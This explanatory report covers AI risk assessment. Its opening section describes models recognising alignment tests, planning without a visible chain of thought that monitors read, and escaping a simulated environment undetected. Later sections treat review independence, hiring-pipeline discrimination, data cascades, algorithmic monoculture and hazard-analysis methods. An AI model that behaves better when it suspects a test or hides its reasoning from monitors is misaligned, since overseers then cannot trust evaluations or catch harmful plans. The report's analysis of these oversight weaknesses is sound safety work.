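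Evidence about misalignment comes largely from tests, and a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI examined why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, and they disagree on whether the cause was improved training or recognition of the test.

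Good behaviour is weaker evidence either way. Suppose that before testing, an assessor puts the chance of a dangerous hidden fault at 10%, and that a model without the fault always passes. If a faulty model can't recognise tests, it fails 90% of the time. If it can, it fails only 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model has the fault is:

can't recognise tests: (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%

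can recognise tests: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

In the second case, the assessor has learned almost nothing. Running more tests of the same kind would help little, because the model would recognise those too. Anthropic accepts that recognition partly undermines its tests, and its report lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes. In March, METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report.

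Developers also monitor models in use. Typically a second AI model reads an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which the agent works through a problem. This is valuable because an agent usually has to write out a complicated plan before it can act on it. But models increasingly solve hard problems without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

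Anthropic's argument about safeguards depends partly on a harmful plan needing many steps, so that a monitor has many chances to notice it. If a plan takes 20 steps and the monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching the plan is:

1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 99%

If the agent reveals less and the monitor's chance of catching it at each step falls to 2%, the chance of catching it at least once in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but real steps aren't, since a monitor that misinterprets one step will probably misinterpret the next.

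AISI's experiments partly support the concern. In the weakest simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert from the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The model's usual safeguards were off, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These figures don't show how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use.

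AISI still considers monitoring useful. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model that can recognise a test and plan without writing out its reasoning could get past both a developer's tests and any monitoring meant to catch what they missed. Investigators would then have little of the model's reasoning to read after an incident.

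### How independent is the review?

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of the misalignment section or cut parts of the review. It used neither right, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The terms have since improved. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

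The company can still remove confidential information. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing, but they can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

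Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a building with some of those companies' staff, and its access depends on Anthropic's permission. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job.

METR has published blunt criticism, so these ties have evidently not silenced it. The more serious problem is that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority to demand documents and order changes. It can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The Illinois audits should be harder for a company to cancel, but the law won't require the first one until 2028, and until then outsiders depend on what developers choose to show them.

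### Catastrophic harms and everyday ones

None of the three dangers in Anthropic's report concerns discrimination, privacy or the emotional dependence that researchers have studied in chatbot users. Developers commonly include test results on bias and on conversations about self-harm in the documents they publish with a new model, often called system cards. But these results don't normally lead to an overall judgement of the risk to people's rights. METR's reviews of the August report deal with catastrophic risk.

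The law has a similar emphasis. The Code of Practice requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and to society, but only its four named risks are compulsory in every assessment. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that slightly misjudged ten million job applicants at thousands of companies would not meet this definition, however large the total loss, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

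There are good reasons to put catastrophes first. They are the most severe harms by any of HUDERIA's criteria, and the least reversible. Only the developer can examine a model like Model 2, whereas an employer or a bank can measure how a model treats its own applicants. Discrimination and data protection law already covers many everyday harms, and people who suffer them can sometimes complain, but nobody can learn from complaints after a catastrophe on the scale these reports consider.

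Everyday harms are already happening, and assessors have far better methods for measuring them than for measuring catastrophic risks. Deployers are poorly placed to deal with these harms when the fault is in the model. If a thousand employers build their hiring tools on one model that undervalues applicants with career gaps, each may see too few cases to detect the pattern, and none can correct the model. A "low" risk rating can also mislead readers who assume it covers every kind of harm.

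The case for putting catastrophes first is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving out other risks. Comparing error rates between groups takes little work compared with arguing about hidden misalignment, and a developer could publish the results with the same kind of overall rating and outside review. A developer that can scan 481 million records for break-ins could also sample conversations about jobs, loans or benefits and check whether its model gives some groups worse advice than others.

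## How a decision at one stage changes the risks at another

When employers build hiring tools on one general-purpose model, the model's developer, the software companies and the employers may each assess their own part and find nothing wrong. But an applicant's result depends on all the parts together, so parts that are acceptable alone can cause harm in combination. Assessing any single part will not reveal that harm.

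### Three filters that each pass the test

US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, to spot possible discrimination. They may investigate if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for management jobs at the supermarket chain, and each of three filters passes women at 90% of the men's rate:

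| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the CV screen | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) | 90% |
| Pass the online test | 200 (40% of 500) | 162 (36% of 450) | 90% |
| Pass the interview | 100 (50% of 200) | 73 (45% of 162) | 90% |

Each filter is well above the threshold, but the whole process is below it:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

If three companies supplied the filters, each could truthfully report that its product had passed. Under US guidelines, employers should check the whole selection process first, which would reveal the gap. But a supplier usually has data only on its own filter.

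The multiplication is valid only if the 90% ratio holds among the people who reach each filter, and it may not. If the CV screen is harder on women, those who get through may be stronger candidates on average and do better than the men at interview. An auditor also can't test each filter on all 2,000 applicants and multiply the results, because the filters may reject the same people. If all three filters were identical, the combined ratio would stay at 90%. The safest check is to compare who applied with who got the job.

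Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, proved that the ratios multiply in this way for people who would be good at the job. Their proof further assumes that the first stage is also judged by how it treats those people, but in practice a CV screen looks for good CVs. Suppose 80 of 100 capable applicants from schools that teach CV writing have a good CV, compared with 50 of 100 equally capable applicants from other schools. The screen passes 90% of the good CVs from each group and nobody else, which leaves 72 people from the first group and 45 from the second. Interviewers then hire a third of those who remain in each group, 24 and 15 people. Both stages treat the groups equally by their own standards, yet capable people from the second group are hired at 63% of the rate of those from the first.

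A later stage can also cancel an earlier correction. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants interviews 20 people and hires two. If everyone has an equal chance, it hires 0.2 minority applicants on average. If minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, the average rises to 0.5, but it returns to 0.2 if the interviewers then favour majority candidates three to one. Interviewers also can't always correct an unfair first stage, because they can only hire people who were selected for an interview.

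The result can be worse for individuals. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, showed that even with two stages there is no limit to how unfair the whole can be, and that simple audits of the stages can miss the unfairness. For example, two equally good engineers might have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one in a team with a star and the other in a team of beginners, and later promotes the best person in each team. Hiring and promotion both look fair, but only the second engineer ever gets promoted. Dwork and colleagues conclude that designers of one stage must take the other into account, though they need not fix every detail of the later stage in advance.

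### Entanglement

The parts of a model are even harder to separate, because it learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others. Changing one input can therefore change the effect of the rest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the supermarket chain's provider removes postcodes from its model and retrains it, the model may rely more on the applicant's school, in which case an earlier finding that the school had little influence would no longer hold. Similarly, reweighting in Amsterdam closed the gap between nationalities but widened the gap for parents.

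Correcting an error at one stage can also make results worse at another. Suppose the ranking tool gets each applicant's years of experience from another company's CV reader, which has a bug and reports two years too few. The ranking model has learned that people with a reading of 3 or more do well, but those people actually have at least five years of experience. When the other company fixes the bug, applicants with three years of experience also get a reading of 3 and go through to interview. The rankings are then worse until somebody retrains the model, even though the readings are correct.

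The CV reader's maker may not know that the ranking tool depends on it. Sculley and colleagues call such systems "undeclared consumers". The supermarket chain could create another undeclared consumer by using the ranking scores to set starting pay without telling the ranking tool's provider. If the provider later changed the scale from 0–100 to 0–10, new employees' pay could change too.

One precaution is to keep using a frozen version of an input until someone has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues point out that the frozen version can become stale and that maintaining several versions costs money. They also recommend watching for changes in a model's predictions within slices of the data, because an average can hide a large change for a small group.

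### Data cascades

Faults in data can take years to surface. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and landslide warnings. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which a problem with data causes further problems later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

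| Cause | Share of interviewees | What went wrong | How teams found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Clean training data, messy real data | Poor performance in use |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Engineers made decisions that needed a doctor or ranger | Poor performance, or experts consulted afterwards |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors and developers had different incentives | Poor performance, damaged relations with partners |
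| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Nobody recorded what the data meant | Mostly by chance, when someone inspected individual items |

Cascades of the first kind took longest to appear, up to two or three years. For example, developers used spotless images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models failed in clinics when images had specks of dust on them. In another project, a model predicted where poachers would strike, but rangers said the places were wrong. Most past attacks were missing from the data. If the rangers had followed the predictions, they might have left other areas open to poachers.

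The percentages describe these 53 people, whom the researchers found partly through personal contacts, so they don't show how common cascades are in AI generally. The interviewees reported their own experiences, which nobody checked against project records. The study is more useful for its account of how the faults escaped notice. Teams measured the accuracy of the whole system and had no separate measure of data quality. They also had little reason to examine the data, because careers and publications depended on models.

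The study predates the widespread use of AI to produce data for other AI. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a later interview study, extends the subject to synthetic data, labels written by models, and models used to judge other models' answers. A fault can now pass from one model to the next even if no person collected false information. If the hiring provider used a chatbot to label 100,000 CVs as strong or weak, the ranking model would learn the chatbot's biases, and a test against labels from the same chatbot would count its biased rankings as correct. The 2026 study recommends collecting evidence that data suit the specific claim they are meant to support. For the hiring provider, that might mean having experienced recruiters independently label a few hundred of the CVs.

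### Divided knowledge

A data fault may be obvious to one organisation and invisible to the next. Suppose the hiring provider now builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model:

| Who | What they can know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, dates of updates | That a supermarket uses the model to rank people |
| Hiring-tool provider | Its own instructions to the model, its test results | The developer's instructions, how recruiters use the ranking |
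| Supermarket chain | Who applied and who got an interview | Why the rankings changed |
| Applicant | Her own record and the outcome | How the tool scored her, who else it turned down |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may withhold information, probably for commercial reasons, or they may not know about the risk themselves. The risk may also arise only when several companies' technologies interact, so nobody could have found it by examining one component. *Position is Power* (2025) describes such an interaction in system prompts. Each company in the chain can add its own prompt without seeing the others, so if the model becomes biased, none of them can tell whether its own prompt, another company's or the combination caused it.

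A supplier's update can invalidate a customer's assessment. Suppose the supermarket chain finds in January that the tool passes women at 88% of the men's rate. In March the developer updates the model and that figure falls to 77%, but the chain's assessment still lists it as 88%. ISO/IEC advises organisations to reassess a system before changing it, but the chain can't do that if nobody tells it about the change.

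A contract could require notice of updates, or let the chain stay on the old version for a few months. The chain can also check for changes itself, with little effort, by writing 1,000 invented applications and having the tool score them every week. If the same applications get different scores, something in the tool has changed. Unlike monitoring a sepsis alert, this check doesn't require waiting for outcomes, and because the applications are invented, the chain doesn't need to keep anyone's personal records. The check won't show whether the new scores are better, and it can miss changes that affect only kinds of applicant the chain didn't include.

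Divided knowledge also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that in hiring, every party can claim to comply with the rules while the combined system discriminates. Regulators mostly check documents and audit reports, which come from the same parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system but recognise that developers and integrators also create risk. This seems right for the supermarket chain, because a rejected applicant needs one organisation to complain to and the chain is the only one she knows. But the chain can answer her properly only if its suppliers have a duty to explain what they changed.

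Such duties are hard to design without knowing who depends on whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have described these relationships in theory much more than they have documented them. A regulator that found a serious fault in a widely used model might therefore be unable to list the employers and banks affected.

### When many employers use the same model

Somebody wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but if the second uses the same software, it may reject her too. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms an *algorithmic monoculture*. Sharing a system is often cheaper than building one, which few organisations can afford to do. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the hundred largest US companies used the same screening service.

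*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents the first formal model of the problem. It compares firms that share one accurate ranking of applicants with firms that each make their own, less accurate one. Firms that share a ranking can hire weaker employees because they all make the same mistakes. Applicants don't necessarily lose on average, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a later model in which monoculture makes them better off. But an average doesn't show what happens to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

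Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured how often this happens. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. The models turned down 41.8% of applications, which a human was then unlikely to consider.

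If every job had rejected people at that rate, independently of the others, the share of people rejected by all four of the jobs they applied for would have been:

0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

The real share was 10%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate. They found that, however many jobs people applied for, more were rejected from all of them than chance would predict. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people.

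Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. Some employers also shared the same model, though few people applied to two of those employers.

The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Some may have been unsuitable for every job they applied for, and separate human recruiters might have rejected them too. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections by different employers were close to independent. The comparison is limited because the experiment's designers tried to make the applications equally attractive. Real applicants vary more, which would produce some repeated rejections even without shared software.

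A simulation suggests that most of the rejected people would have been recommended for some other job. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. With a more realistic choice of jobs, they would have needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

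The study also found discrimination that pooled figures had hidden. Across all jobs, the models recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City's official example of a hiring audit appears to pool data the same way, so an audit that followed it could miss this discrimination.

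None of the 156 employers could have discovered the repeated rejections from its own records. The supplier could have, and so could a regulator with access to the supplier's data. Using several suppliers may help less than expected. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that systems produce more similar outcomes when they share components, such as training data, even if different companies sell the systems. For example, lenders that buy different credit scores built on the same payment records could still reject the same applicants.

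### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers have used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) since the 1940s to find faults in systems with many parts. Analysts go through a system one component or step at a time. They grade each possible failure on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the grades. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a newer method by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask which instructions could cause a loss if given wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all.

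Applied to the supermarket chain's ranking tool, the methods might produce these findings:

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The CV reader | A suitable person never gets an interview |
| Finds | The reader skips the second column of a two-column CV | The manager keeps the limit of twenty files per job after applications triple |
| Cause | The reader's maker tested only simple layouts | Nobody tells the manager how many suitable people are below the limit |
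| Result | Priority score: severity 6 × occurrence 4 × detection 8 = 192 out of 1,000 | A requirement: review the limit whenever the number of applications changes by a fifth |

FMEA could easily miss the problem with the limit, because the tool, the recruiters and the manager are all doing what they are supposed to do. STPA, however, gives no score to help a team decide what to fix first. FMEA does give a score, but like other scores made by multiplying grades, it can be the same for very different risks.

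A *fault tree* can show some of the connections that FMEA leaves out. It starts with the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In an example from *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a patient gets a wrong prescription only if the model is wrong and the doctor misses the error. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor misses 20% of its errors, 1% of patients get a wrong prescription. But if doctors come to trust the model and miss 60% of its errors, the figure rises to 3%, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

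### What the methods found in AI systems

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA on software that generates images from text. They covered three stages: preparing the training data, connecting the model to other software, and use by a filmmaker. At these stages, they found 22, 14 and 11 possible failures with FMEA and 22, 16 and 9 unsafe actions with STPA, a total of 47 each.

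Both methods showed that a filter for removing foreign words from the training data might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups might then find the software less useful. STPA also identified two problems between teams that a test of the model alone would have missed. The ethics staff might send their filtering rules too late for the engineers to use, and the engineers might never see what the final image filter blocked.

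The six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours each, or 60 to 72 hours in total, plus three workshops with artists and eight expert interviews. A large company can spare that time, but it is a lot for a school that wants to buy one program. The researchers were not veteran safety engineers, and they call the results illustrative. Nobody knows how many of the predicted failures would occur, or how many the analyses missed.

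In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin pump controller and an image generator. They found that its main steps work for AI but need adapting, for instance because it is harder to describe how an opaque model makes decisions than how a simple formula does. Gathering the information took time here too. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

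It is less clear that STPA finds more than FMEA. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results. That system did not learn from data, and its parts and their connections were well understood, so STPA may have had less to add. STPA can also overlook early stages. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), most studies that used it on machine learning looked only at what happens after deployment, although the cause of a failure may be in the training data. FMEA is becoming broader. The version in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers unclear responsibilities, people's excessive trust in software and poor communication between AI agents.

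The choice of assessment method may matter less than who applies it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), a study of recruitment and other settings, found that a team's make-up affected which hazards it could identify. Knowledge of hiring, bias and research methods all helped.

Language models can reduce the work of hazard analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), researchers had them work through the System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) checklist of ways an action can go wrong, for people to review. However, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* warns that relying on the same model repeatedly can reproduce the same assumptions. If every company used the same chatbot to look for hazards, they might all overlook the same ones.

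### Where should the analysis stop?

Critics can object that an analysis of the whole system has no natural boundary. The ranking tool affects who gets work, which affects family incomes, children's schooling and the next generation of applicants. A team could never follow every connection, so it would have to stop somewhere, and it could choose a point that suited it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the results can vary drastically with the scope.

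In STPA, the team draws the boundary around what the people responsible can control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up barriers on that roof but not on the neighbour's. By this rule, the supermarket chain would include the twenty-file limit and its contract with the provider and leave out the schools. The team can also start from a short list of losses and ignore connections that don't lead to any of them. It can repeat the analysis later with a wider boundary if complaints or monitoring reveal something it left out.

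This makes the work manageable, but it excludes harms that no single organisation controls. The chain can't decide which software its competitors buy, so its analysis would leave out repeated rejection across employers, as would every competitor's. The software supplier has more control, and a regulator has more still. The chain should therefore list the possible harms it excluded and who could examine them, and send the list to the supplier and the regulator. A regulator that received the same entry from fifty employers would have good reason to ask the supplier for its data.
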